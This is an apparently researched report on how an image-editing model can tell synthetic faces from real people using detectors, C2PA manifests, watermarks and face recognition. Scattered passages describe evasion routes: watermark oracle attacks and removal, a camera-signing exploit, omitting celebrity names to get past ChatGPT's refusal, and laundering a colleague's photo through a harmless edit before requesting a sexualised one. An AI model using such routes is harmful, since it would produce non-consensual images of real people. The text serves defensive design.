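Two more years of work have not closed the gap. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It keeps screenshots and compressed copies because people come across pictures in that form. It covers public events, advertising and sport as well as portraits. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted as genuine, so guessing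 gives 50%.

| Detector | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialist models that handle pictures and text (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best single model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The general-purpose models did best, but partly for reasons that would not help with a stranger's portrait. Some drew on knowledge of events, as when Moonshot's Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question. Some also benefited from the rest of the post. For 126 images, the researchers tested both the whole post and the picture alone. With only the picture, the share that Gemini caught fell from 78% to 60%, and the share that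 GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 62% to 34%. The colleague's office portrait would reach an editor with no caption and no famous event to check it against. But Yu and colleagues turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

Routine compression and resizing can also make detectors less accurate. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice but many detectors depend on. In *Look Closer* (2026), one detector's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 80.7% after JPEG compression and to 86.8% after the picture's resolution was halved. The effect varies with the model that generated the picture. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that under heavy compression one detector was right on only 73.8% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 81.7% of those from FLUX.2, but remained almost perfect on those from Google's Nano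 Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. In *SynthForensics* (2026), which tested video, heavy compression lowered the scores of leading face-based detectors by 25 to 40 points on one of the test sets.

An image editor may shrink an upload before its models process it, so a detector should examine the file as the user sent it. This avoids some of the damage, but it won't recover what a messaging app or a screenshot has already removed.

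The most encouraging recent result comes from *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), published in November. On collections of pictures from outside the laboratory, most earlier detectors scored between 46% and 75%, while the new method scored between 95% and 98%. It was trained on pictures from a single generator and still recognised the output of many others. That may be a real advance, but high scores on several collections don't guarantee a high score on another. One of the detectors that Yu and colleagues built for comparison averaged 95.0% across eight other collections but only 60.6% on theirs. Their October test did not include the new method.

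### What a detector's verdict is worth

How much a verdict should change the editing model's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the verdict appears for AI images as for photographs. In Yu and colleagues' test, a visual detector flagged, on average, 27.6% of AI images and 11.6% of photographs, a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. A flag from Gemini 3.8 Flash had a ratio of about 38, which makes it fairly strong evidence.

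Suppose one upload in ten is a synthetic face, the rest are photographs of real people, and Gemini's error rates apply to these uploads. Out of 10,000 uploads, Gemini would flag as synthetic 600 of the 1,000 synthetic faces and about 141 of the 9,000 photographs, so about 19% of the flagged pictures would show real people. An editor that refuses sexualised edits whenever the chance of a real person is above 0.1% would have to refuse such edits to every flagged picture, including the 600 synthetic faces.

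To meet that 0.1% limit while catching 60% of the synthetic faces, a detector could mistake no more than about one real photograph in 15,000 for a synthetic one. To be 95% confident that a detector was that accurate, researchers would have to test it on about 45,000 real photographs without a mistake. Yu and colleagues used 638, and Gemini misjudged ten of them.

A flag can still change the decision when the possible harm is less serious. Suppose that placing a real person in a false scene would be wrongful in 5% of cases, because most people are editing themselves or friends who are in on the joke. A flag lowers the chance that the person is real from 90% to 19%, so the chance of a wrongful edit falls from 4.5% (90% × 5%) to just under 1% (19% × 5%), which is below the illustrative 1% threshold for false scenes. If the detector does not flag the picture, the chance that the person is real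 rises only from 90% to about 96%.

Both calculations assume that a synthetic picture shows nobody real. That assumption is often false.

### Real people in synthetic pictures

Suppose a user asks for a new background behind the colleague, and the editor rightly agrees. It may regenerate the colleague's face along with the background. The user then uploads the result and asks the editor to put the colleague in a swimsuit. Because of the harmless first edit, a perfect detector will report that the pixels are synthetic. If the editor takes this to mean that nobody real is in the picture, it will sexualise the colleague.

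The detector would have been correct, because it judges how the picture was made. Chandra and colleagues count a picture as fake if someone generated or manipulated it, and Yu and colleagues told the general-purpose models to count AI-enhanced pictures as fake too. By these definitions, a holiday snapshot sharpened with AI is fake, although everyone in it exists. Most of the detectors in Yu and colleagues' test missed small edits to real photographs. This failure can help an image-editing model, since the person in an edited photograph is usually still real.

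A generator can also make a new picture of a real person. In their second experiment, Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT photographs of 100 celebrities and asked for the same person in a different pose. ChatGPT refused requests that named a celebrity, so they left out the names. It still refused a few, including Tom Hanks, and they chose other people instead. They then showed 115 participants either the photograph or the synthetic version, along with the celebrity's name. Participants correctly judged whether the picture was real 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Knowing the celebrity's face well made people better at accepting real photographs but, if anything, slightly worse at catching synthetic ones. Another 127 people, who saw two genuine photographs beside each picture, were right only 58% of the time.

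The film stars' fame may have helped ChatGPT, because its training data probably included many pictures of them. But the method needs only one photograph, so a user who has the colleague's portrait could try it too.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a generated face depicts a real person. To make their test portraits, Kim and Kim showed each generator a real photograph, had it write a prompt to recreate the picture as accurately as possible, and then generated a new portrait from that prompt. How closely the new portrait depicts the person in the photograph depends on how much of their likeness the prompt captured. As a precaution, Kim and Kim never showed a participant two versions of the same person in the main test.

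A generated face can resemble a real person even if nobody intended it as a portrait. In *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021), Webster, Rabin and colleagues challenged the idea that a GAN's faces are always new. They built a program that picks out generated faces with the same identity as someone in the training photographs, even where the generator has not copied any particular photograph. The risk is higher for people who appear often in the training data, and a diverse collection does not remove it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than a thousand training images from diffusion models, including photographs of individual people.

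Neither result shows how often an ordinary user's synthetic face recognisably resembles a real person. This hardly matters for background changes, but even a rare resemblance matters for sexualised edits. If one synthetic face in 500 were recognisable as a real person, a face that a flawless detector had identified as synthetic would still have a 0.2% chance of resembling someone recognisably, which is twice the illustrative limit. The shop may be honest about how it made its catalogue model and still not know that she looks like a woman in the training data.

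If an image-editing model judges from the picture that a face is synthetic, it should somewhat lower its estimate of the chance that the face is real, but never treat that judgment alone as permission to make the edit. To learn more, it needs other evidence, such as a provenance manifest, a watermark or a comparison with known faces.

### Whose faces the errors fall on

Average error rates can hide differences between groups, and the two possible errors do different harm. A real person may lose protection against a wrongful edit if a detector mistakes their photograph for a synthetic picture, whereas the opposite mistake may lead the model to wrongly refuse a user's request.

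OpenAI's classifier shows the clearest difference by age. It labeled about a fifth of the photorealistic adults as children, presumably mostly those with young-looking faces. OpenAI published separate results for adults and children but not by sex or skin tone.

Most of the evidence on skin tone comes from human judges. Gray and colleagues' participants, whatever their own ethnicity, tended to be better at detecting synthetic faces when the faces were not White. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes earlier work in which people judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces. If human reviewers made the decisions, they would then be more likely to wrongly refuse a shop with a White synthetic model than one with a Black synthetic model. A detector trained on people's guesses could pick up the same bias.

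Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by skin colour in the performance of the image detectors they tested. This is weak reassurance because, as the researchers suggest, the detectors were so close to guessing that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

Accuracy also varies by viewer. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. Women in their fifties scored about 8 points lower than men of the same age, and women in their sixties about 16 points lower. Participants on computers showed no such difference between the sexes, but few of them were over 40. These differences are between viewers, so they are relevant to choosing who reviews pictures and on which screen, but they don't show whether old or young faces are harder to judge.

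To find out whether a detector protects everyone equally, a developer has to measure how often it wrongly flags real photographs in each group, which takes many more photographs than most tests contain. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of real photographs from one group and 5% from another, a test with 100 from each group will typically produce about two errors for the first and five for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

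## What provenance data can and cannot say

A detector that uses only pixels has to guess how a picture was made, but some files record this in a C2PA manifest or a watermark. An image-editing model that reads either one still has to decide how much the picture's history reveals about the person in it.

### Inside a C2PA manifest

Suppose the shop made its catalogue model with a generator that supports the C2PA standard. When the generator saves the picture, it writes a manifest into the same file. The standard's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026), describes the manifest's parts.

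The first part is a set of statements called assertions. One lists actions, such as creating or cropping the picture, and can give the kind of source the picture came from. Others may hold a thumbnail or details of the device. For the catalogue model, the most important assertion for an editor is the one recording that a generative model created the picture.

If the software started from an existing picture, the manifest can list that picture as an ingredient. If the shop later gives the model a new background, the first picture becomes the parent of the second, and the software normally copies the parent's manifest into the new file. This way, a picture can carry its history through many edits. The last manifest is the newest and describes the current version.

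The manifest also contains a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash. If someone copied the catalogue model's manifest onto the colleague's portrait, the hash would not match the portrait. The manifest is usually stored inside the file it describes, so the calculation skips that part of the file.

The generator then gathers references to the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes "created with generative AI" to "taken with a camera", the check fails.

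A valid signature proves only that someone with a certain key signed the claim, and anyone can make a key. The manifest therefore includes a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular company or product. C2PA (2025) uses the same type of certificate as secure websites and keeps an official list of trusted authorities. The editor traces the certificate to an authority on that list. It should also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key.

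A manifest that passes every check shows who signed the assertions, and that nobody has changed them or the picture since. The assertions may still have been false when they were signed. How far anyone should believe a manifest therefore depends on how far they trust its signer, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

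### Created with AI or edited with AI

The source labels come mainly from *Digital Source Type*, a list that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains for news organisations. These are its most relevant definitions, with what each implies for an image editor.

| Label | Meaning | What it suggests about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera recorded a real-life source | Probably real |
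| Multi-frame computational capture | A camera merged several frames without generative AI, as many phones do | Probably real |
| Created using generative AI | A model trained on captured content made the picture | Possibly synthetic, possibly a likeness of someone real |
| Edited using generative AI | A generative model corrected, enhanced or extended an existing picture | Usually as real as in the original |
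| Composite including generative AI elements | At least one of several combined elements came from generative AI | Depends on which element |
| Screen capture | The picture shows the contents of a screen | Almost nothing |

An editor that checks only whether AI was involved will get the same result for the catalogue model and the colleague's portrait with a new background. The colleague's safety may depend on the difference between the two images' labels, which should be "created" for the catalogue model and "edited" for the portrait.

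Even that difference is not always clear, because a generative editor often redraws the whole picture. If it puts the colleague in a new pose in a new room, no original pixel remains, and a signer could reasonably choose "created". The ingredients list would then be the only part of the manifest to show that the picture began as a photograph of somebody. An editor should therefore read the label and the ingredients together, and give a "created" label more weight when the manifest lists no earlier picture.

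### Watermarks and who can read them

Metadata is easy to lose, so some companies also add a watermark to the pixels. The watermark can hold only a little information, often just a number that links to a fuller record in a database.

OpenAI began adding C2PA manifests to DALL·E 3 pictures in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the two as complementary because a manifest gives more detail and a watermark can survive a screenshot.

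The company that controls the matching decoder decides who can read a watermark. It may keep the decoder private, license it to a few trusted organisations or open it to everyone. Young and colleagues warn that open access lets an attacker alter a picture a little, check whether the decoder still finds the mark, and repeat until it doesn't. This is called an oracle attack, and it can also help the attacker work out how the watermark functions.

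Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checking page, and since July 2026 developers have been able to send files to a checking service from their own software. OpenAI's guide to that service, *Content provenance*, describes strict rate limits, which developers can apply to raise. Another company's image editor could use the service to check uploads, but one with heavy traffic would need OpenAI to approve a higher limit.

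The service checks only for OpenAI's own signals. It returns "not detected" for a picture from another company's generator, even if the picture carries that company's mark. Meta, for example, uses its own watermark, Content Seal, which survives cropping, compression and screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive*. To cover the main generators, an editing model has to consult several decoders, and it may not have access to some of them.

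A detected watermark also means less than users may suppose. OpenAI says on its checking page that the tool looks for signs that its products "processed" a file. If the user had ChatGPT change the background behind the colleague, the edited image should contain SynthID even though the colleague is real. The watermark result can include the model and the time, but it has no source label to distinguish a new picture from an edited photograph. A watermark without a manifest is therefore much weaker evidence that a face is synthetic.

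### How much a manifest should change the estimate

As an illustration, suppose that 30% of the photorealistic people in an editor's uploads come from pictures that a model generated from scratch, and the other 70% from photographs. Suppose also that a valid manifest with the "created using generative AI" label appears on 30% of the generated pictures and, through error or deceit, on 0.1% of the photographs.

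Of 10,000 uploads, 3,000 are generated and 7,000 are photographs. The label appears on 900 of the generated pictures and on 7 of the photographs. If the editor finds the label, the probability that the picture is generated rises from 30% to 900/907, or about 99%.

If the editor finds no such label, 2,100 generated pictures and 6,993 photographs remain. The probability that the picture is generated falls only to 2,100/9,093, or about 23%, because most generated pictures have no label either.

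The likelihood ratios show the same imbalance. The label has a ratio of 300, meaning it is 300 times as common on generated pictures as on photographs, while a flag from the best single model in Yu and colleagues' test of detectors had a ratio of about 38. A missing label has a ratio of 0.7, which is only weak evidence that a picture is a photograph, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way.

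These results depend on how many companies mark their pictures and on what the editor looks for. The table keeps the 30% starting point and changes the other assumptions.

| Signal and assumptions | Appears on generated pictures | Appears on photographs | Generated, if found | Generated, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Created" label | 30% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 23.1% |
| "Created" label, after wide adoption | 80% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 7.9% |
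| "Created" label, often false | 30% | 2% | 86.5% | 23.4% |
| Any sign of AI use, including small edits | 80% | 20% | 63.2% | 9.7% |

False labels mainly weaken the evidence a label provides, while wide adoption mainly makes a missing label more informative. In the last row, the editor treats labels for creation and editing as the same. A labeled upload then has more than a one-in-three chance of being a photograph, even though most generated pictures carry a label.

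The calculation so far concerns how someone made the picture, but the right edit depends on whether the person in it is real. Suppose that one in 20 of the correctly labelled pictures shows a real person, because the user generated it from a photograph. That adds 45 pictures to the 7 mislabelled photographs, so 52 of the 907 labelled pictures, or 5.7%, show someone real. Stronger cryptography would remove the 7 mislabelled photographs but leave the other 45, because their labels are correct.

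For a sexualised edit, a 5.7% chance that the person is real is far above the illustrative limit of 0.1%, so the editor should refuse even with a flawless manifest. For a false scene, the label can change the decision. If 5% of such requests are wrongful when the person is real, the label lowers the chance of a wrongful edit from about 3.9% to about 0.3%, across the illustrative 1% threshold.

### How the record gets lost

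A manifest can disappear without anyone trying to hide anything. Some social networks strip metadata when a user uploads a picture. A screenshot is a new file with no history, and converting or resizing a picture can break the link between the file and its manifest. The manifest check, like a pixel detector, therefore has to use the file as the user sent it.

A watermark can sometimes lead back to the lost manifest, if the company that made the picture kept a copy in a database. Young and colleagues assessed 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that stay similar when a picture changes slightly), and judged that 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

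A screenshot usually fails the second test because its contents differ from the original's. The watermark may still identify the stored manifest, but the editor can't be certain what has changed since. Young and colleagues would give such uncertain matches to investigators but not to the public. An image editor can use them too, as long as it treats them as weaker evidence and doesn't present them to the user as proof.

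Determined people can also remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove them almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and research in which ordinary AI editing broke watermarks built to survive cropping and compression. Passing a picture through a second company's editor may therefore erase the first company's mark, even if the user didn't intend it.

Many pictures never had a provenance record. Young and colleagues list recent cameras and phones that can sign photographs, including Google's Pixel 10, the Leica M11-P and the Canon EOS R1, but people will keep uploading pictures from older devices for years. Young and colleagues also expect malicious content from open-source models, which people can run on their own computers, to be unmarked. In their analysis, most files will give no usable result until C2PA is more common.

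Genuine selfies therefore normally have no provenance data. An editor that refused every upload without it would turn away most of its users. In the illustration, an editor that treated missing data as proof of a real photograph would be wrong about more than a fifth of the uploads that lack it. OpenAI's own checking tool reports no conclusion when it finds nothing.

### False and misleading records

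In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack found that, in multiple-exposure mode, the camera would also sign a picture from a camera without a certificate. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that by then Horshack had also converted an AI picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign it.

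Revoking the certificates did not fully solve the problem. A camera could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The available verification tools also did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack turned on that check, his pictures failed it. The developer of an image editor should make sure that this check is on and that the list of trusted authorities is current.

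A false camera label like the pug's would be serious for a newspaper, but with an image-editing model it mostly leads to wrongful refusals, because the model would treat a synthetic face as real. The colleague is in more danger from the opposite mistake, in which the model takes a real portrait to be AI-generated.

Someone can cause that mistake without forging anything. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker asks an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph and receives an accurate manifest recording that AI edited part of the picture. A crude checker then reports the whole photograph as AI-generated. Young and colleagues suggest showing where the edits were and what the original looked like. An image-editing model can use the same details. If AI changed only a corner of the wall, the face beside it still comes from the photograph.

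False labels are easiest to produce on a personal computer, because the owner usually controls every program on it and can change the software that writes the assertions or use its signing key to sign other files. A user could sign the colleague's portrait as "created using generative AI", for example. Signing in a company's own data centre is much safer. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can reflect how secure the signing environment was, so an editor can give more weight to a label from a generator's servers than to one from a desktop program.

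Attackers can also forge watermarks. Young et al. consider copying the pattern from one picture into another difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning. Someone who only wants an AI company's watermark on the colleague's portrait can get it more easily by asking that company's editor for a new background.

### The marking duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act now requires much of this marking. Since 2 August 2026, anyone covered by its deepfake rule has had to disclose clearly that a realistic picture of a real person is artificial. A separate rule requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, an amendment delayed that rule from the same date to 2 December 2026, so it is now in force too.

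The deepfake label is for people, and the machine-readable mark is for software, including image editors. People have to be able to recognise the label, so The Decoder considers it an open question whether an invisible watermark such as Meta's is enough. Providers must meet the machine-readable marking duty as far as is technically feasible, and Young and colleagues give the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI contributed to and supports a code of practice on marking.

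An image editor offered in the EU must mark the pictures it returns, but this duty does not require it to check uploads for marks. More uploads should now have one, so over time a missing mark should become better evidence that an upload is a photograph, as in the table's second row. Pictures made before the rule, files whose marks have been removed, and output from providers that ignore the law will limit this improvement.

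The rule covers manipulated pictures as well as generated ones, so more photographs of real people will carry a machine-readable sign of AI use. An editing model that treats every such sign as proof that a picture shows no real person will become less accurate as more providers comply. To tell the difference, it needs the source label and the ingredients, which a provider may not include in a simple watermark.

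A California law deals more directly with lost metadata. Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, while legislators were still amending it. Under the version they described, large platforms will have to preserve provenance data where feasible from January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones will have to let owners add it to their pictures from 2028.

### A character with a friend's photograph in her past

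A manifest records how someone made a file, but it does not establish whom the picture depicts or whether that person agreed to anything. C2PA lets outside organisations define their own assertions, so a signer could add one stating that the person depicted consented, but the signature would prove only who made the statement.

The manifest's ingredients list can still provide a clue about whether a face is real. In *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, the character designer whose work kept failing wanted a sheet showing a fictional woman, "Sanne de Vries", from four sides. The app's standing instructions said that every face belonged to a fictional character. When someone asked to see the picture, the designer explained that it came from a chain of images that began with a photograph of a friend, who had posed to show the clothes. The designer said the edits had produced a completely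 different person in the same outfit.

The designer may well be right, but the instructions would be the same if the face had hardly changed. If every tool in the chain had written a manifest and kept the earlier ones, the newest file would be correctly labelled as AI-generated, but it could also be traced back through each version to a camera capture, perhaps with a thumbnail of the friend. An editor could then compare the first face with the last. The claim that Sanne is fictional would be more believable if the faces clearly differed. If each step had changed only the pose or the lighting, Sanne would still be the friend, just with a different name. Even without a comparison, the camera capture would be a reason to doubt the blanket statement that nobody was real.

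That history would reduce the friend's privacy. Each new version could contain the original photograph, and anyone who received the character sheet could extract that photograph. The woman who blogs anonymously about her illness would be worse off, because a thumbnail of the snapshot she started from would show what she looks like.

C2PA allows software to redact parts of an ingredient's history, such as a thumbnail, or the reference to an earlier picture together with that picture's manifest. The software must record that it removed something and what type of thing it was, and it may not remove the list of actions or the hash. An earlier edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* also strongly encourages developers to let people control whether a file includes certain provenance data.

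The blogger could use redaction to protect herself, and someone else could use it to hide the colleague's portrait. Both files would show the same gap. Treating every gap as suspicious penalises people for guarding their privacy, but if the editor ignores the gap, it loses the warning that an earlier picture existed.

A tool can avoid part of this conflict by leaving out the thumbnail and keeping the source label. The label then shows the next editor that the chain began with a photograph, but not what was in it. The company behind an editor can also keep a private log of its own edits and, when one of its pictures comes back, check whether it started as a user's photograph. That would catch the user who asks for a new background behind the colleague and then returns with the result to ask for the swimsuit. But it would also mean storing information about what people upload, and it wouldn't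 help if the user took the picture to another company's editor.

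## Whether to use face recognition

A manifest can show that a picture began as a photograph of a person, but not who the person is. Face recognition is the main automatic way to identify them. It has become very accurate, but it can recognise only people whose faces are already on a list. The developer of an image editor therefore has to decide whether to keep such a list and, if so, whose faces to include.

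### From a face to a match

A recognition program first finds the face, crops it, and turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding or template. Its developers train it to produce similar numbers for pictures of the same person and different numbers for pictures of different people.

To compare two faces, the program measures how close their embeddings are and gives the pair a similarity score. The system's owner sets a cut-off for this score, as Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The program treats a pair that scores above the cut-off as the same person and a pair below it as different people.

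Lowering the cut-off causes more false matches, in which the program treats two people as the same person, while raising it causes the program to miss more true matches, for example because the person has aged or turned away from the camera. Better algorithms reduce both errors. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

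### Four options

The simplest option is not to use face recognition. The editor still uses face detection to detect that a photorealistic adult is present, and it evaluates the request based on the edit and the conversation. It creates no face embeddings and has no list of known faces to protect. It can still respond to a name in the instruction, but it will treat an unnamed photograph of the politician like one of the colleague.

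Matching faces against a list of public figures would fix that. Their faces are the most useful for political lies and fake endorsements, and the developer can easily find reference photographs of them. The list would help most with false scenes, where the right answer may differ for a politician and a private person. It would not help when the picture shows someone who isn't on the list, such as the user's colleague.

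The colleague could enrol herself on a list of protected people, and the editor could then refuse harmful edits of her face whoever asks. But she would have to know that the list exists, trust the company with her face, and do the same for every other company that runs an editor. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, a help page from a platform that offers many companies' models, advises users that a prompt blocked on one model often passes on another.

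People could also enrol to give permission. A user who wants to see a swimsuit on their own body would register their face once, and the editor would compare each uploaded portrait with that template alone. This is the only option that can distinguish the user's selfie from a colleague's portrait without identifying the colleague.

Finally, an editor could match uploads against everyone it can find pictures of. This would protect people who have never heard of the editor. It could also reveal that a shop's synthetic catalogue model happens to look like a real woman. The search would be fast enough, since ROC (2025), a face recognition company, reports searching 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in NIST's tests.

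### How errors grow with the list

Suppose the cut-off allows one false match per million comparisons between strangers. Someone who is not on the list has to avoid a false match with every person who is. If the list has N people and the false match rate is f, the probability of avoiding them all is (1 − f)^N, so the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

When the result is small, it is close to N × f. In Grother's example, a casino compares its visitors with a book of 500 known cheats. At one false match per million comparisons, the casino would flag about one honest visitor in 2,000, or about five a day if 10,000 people visit daily.

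An image editor has far more users than a casino has visitors. The table shows how many of a million uploads face recognition would wrongly flag if nobody in them were on the list.

| People on the list | At one false match per million comparisons | At one per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Almost none |
| 10,000 | About 10,000 (1%) | 10 |
| 1 million | About 632,000 (63%) | About 1,000 (0.1%) |
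| 10 million | Nearly all | About 10,000 (1%) |

A rate that sounds negligible, and is tolerable for a list of celebrities, is therefore too high for a list the size of a country. The usual remedy is to raise the cut-off for a match. Grother also notes that some algorithms don't follow the formula and keep roughly the same rate of false alarms as the list grows.

The formula also uses a single false match rate, although the rate varies between groups. In NIST's tests, most algorithms have made more false matches among women, among East Asian and African people, and among the old and the very young. Grother shows results for one algorithm from 2023 at a single cut-off. Comparing strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

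The make-up of the list also matters, because most false matches occur within a group. In another of Grother's examples, a list of 100,000 people includes 20,000 from a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of one in ten million. If the system searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of them on the list, it wrongly flags about 200 from the smaller group and 8 from the larger. If a developer fills a list with film stars of one sex, age and region, most false matches will probably fall on users who share those traits.

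Human reviewers won't reliably correct these mistakes. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained.

### What the best systems achieve

NIST tests algorithms by searching for a face in a list of millions. It measures misses, where the search fails to return a person who is on the list, and false alarms, where it returns someone even though the person is not on the list. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of the results from March 2023, gives the lowest miss rate in each test when the cut-off allowed false alarms in 0.3% of searches.

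| Picture searched for | Pictures on the list | Searches missed by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Police mugshot | 12 million mugshots | 0.12% |
| Police mugshot | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.10% |
| Webcam picture | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.65% |
| Border photograph, at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million border photographs | 1.23% |
| Immigration kiosk picture | 1.6 million visa photographs | 4.77% |
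| Side view | 1.6 million mugshots | 5.89% |

A false alarm rate of 0.3% on the list of 12 million implies about one false match per four billion comparisons. So checking pictures against a list of ten million need not flag everyone. The best algorithms can use a very strict cut-off and still find nearly everyone they should, at least when both pictures are good.

Accuracy has continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots, and that it had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a test that matches visa and border photographs. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a list of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search the list with later pictures of himself. The algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for pictures that included a full side view from 2014 and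 a driving licence photograph from 2021.

Faces are harder to recognize in the pictures people upload to an image editor than in mugshots. NIST describes its main test set as "reasonably well-controlled" portraits, whereas people upload party snapshots, faces behind sunglasses and screenshots of screenshots. Grother expects a leading algorithm to succeed every time, apart from problems such as twins, if the person is on the list, the reference photograph isn't too old, the quality is adequate and nobody has manipulated the picture. Many uploads won't meet the last condition, because they will already have been through a beauty filter or another editor.

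A face recognition program may give two different people a high similarity score when their faces are only about 32 by 24 pixels. An editor should therefore not run recognition on tiny background faces in a street photograph, or on a shrunken copy of an upload.

### Why "no match" tells the editor so little

A match can show that a face probably belongs to someone on the list. If there is no match, the face may belong to a private person or to no real person, and these are the two cases the editor most needs to distinguish.

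Suppose a face recognition search compares 10,000 uploads with a list of 10,000 public figures. Of the uploads, 200 show someone on the list, 6,800 show private people and 3,000 show synthetic faces. The search misses 2% of the 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other uploads.

| Who is in the picture | Uploads | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed public figure | 200 | 196 | 4 |
| A private person | 6,800 | 68 | 6,732 |
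| A synthetic face | 3,000 | 30 | 2,970 |

A match raises the probability that the picture shows a public figure from 2% to 67%. But a search that finds nothing provides no evidence about whether the face is synthetic or belongs to a private person. The likelihood ratio is 1, so synthetic faces make up 30.6% of these two groups both before and after the search. An editor that takes "no match" to mean the picture shows no real person would allow the swimsuit edit of the colleague.

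A longer list helps less than one might expect. Suppose 7,000 of the uploads show real people, 3,000 show synthetic faces, and the list holds 90% of all real people. If the search misses only 1% of those on the list, about 760 real people and almost all the synthetic faces will have no match. The probability that an unmatched face is real falls from 70% to about 20%, which is still 200 times the illustrative 0.1% limit for sexualised edits. If the list held everyone alive and the search performed as well as the best algorithm of 2023 did on mugshots, the probability would be about 0.3%, or three times the limit.

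Checking for permission is the opposite case, because the editor makes the edit when the face matches. Suppose it receives a million swimsuit requests, half showing the user's own enrolled face and half showing someone else's. If the check missed 2% of true matches and made one false match per million comparisons, it would pass about 490,000 requests of the first kind and, on average, fewer than one of the second. A match is therefore far stronger evidence than any detector or manifest provides, and easily strong enough for the 0.1% limit.

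An identical twin would often pass the check, and false matches are more common between people of the same sex, age and background than between random strangers. The user may also have enrolled someone else's face. If that happened in one case in 500, the chance of a wrongful match would be 0.2%, twice the limit, however good the algorithm. The check therefore can't be more reliable than the selfie test at enrolment.

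The editor can also skip recognition when the result wouldn't change its answer, such as when a user asks for a new background. It already refuses to sexualise an unknown adult, so a protection list adds little there, though a match on a permission list could lead it to make the edit. Lists of public figures and protected people are mainly useful for false scenes and other edits where the answer is in doubt. Running the search only for those requests reduces false alarms and the number of faces the company has to process.

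### The cost to people who never used the editor

To find out whether the colleague is on a list, the editor has to compute an embedding of her face, even if she has never used the service and doesn't know that someone has uploaded her portrait. A company with a list of a few thousand consenting people can thus end up scanning the faces of millions who did not consent.

The list can leak, and people can't replace their faces as they would a leaked password. Storing only embeddings reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) rebuilt faces from embeddings well enough for a recognition system to accept many of them. A list of people who asked for protection would be particularly sensitive, because some of them would have joined after being abused.

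A company may also find new uses for a list, or a government may demand access to it. In an image editor, a false match usually means that someone is refused an edit. Police reliance on face searches contributed to the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both of which Grother discusses. He also cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system for spotting suspected shoplifters produced thousands of false matches. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using such technology for five years.

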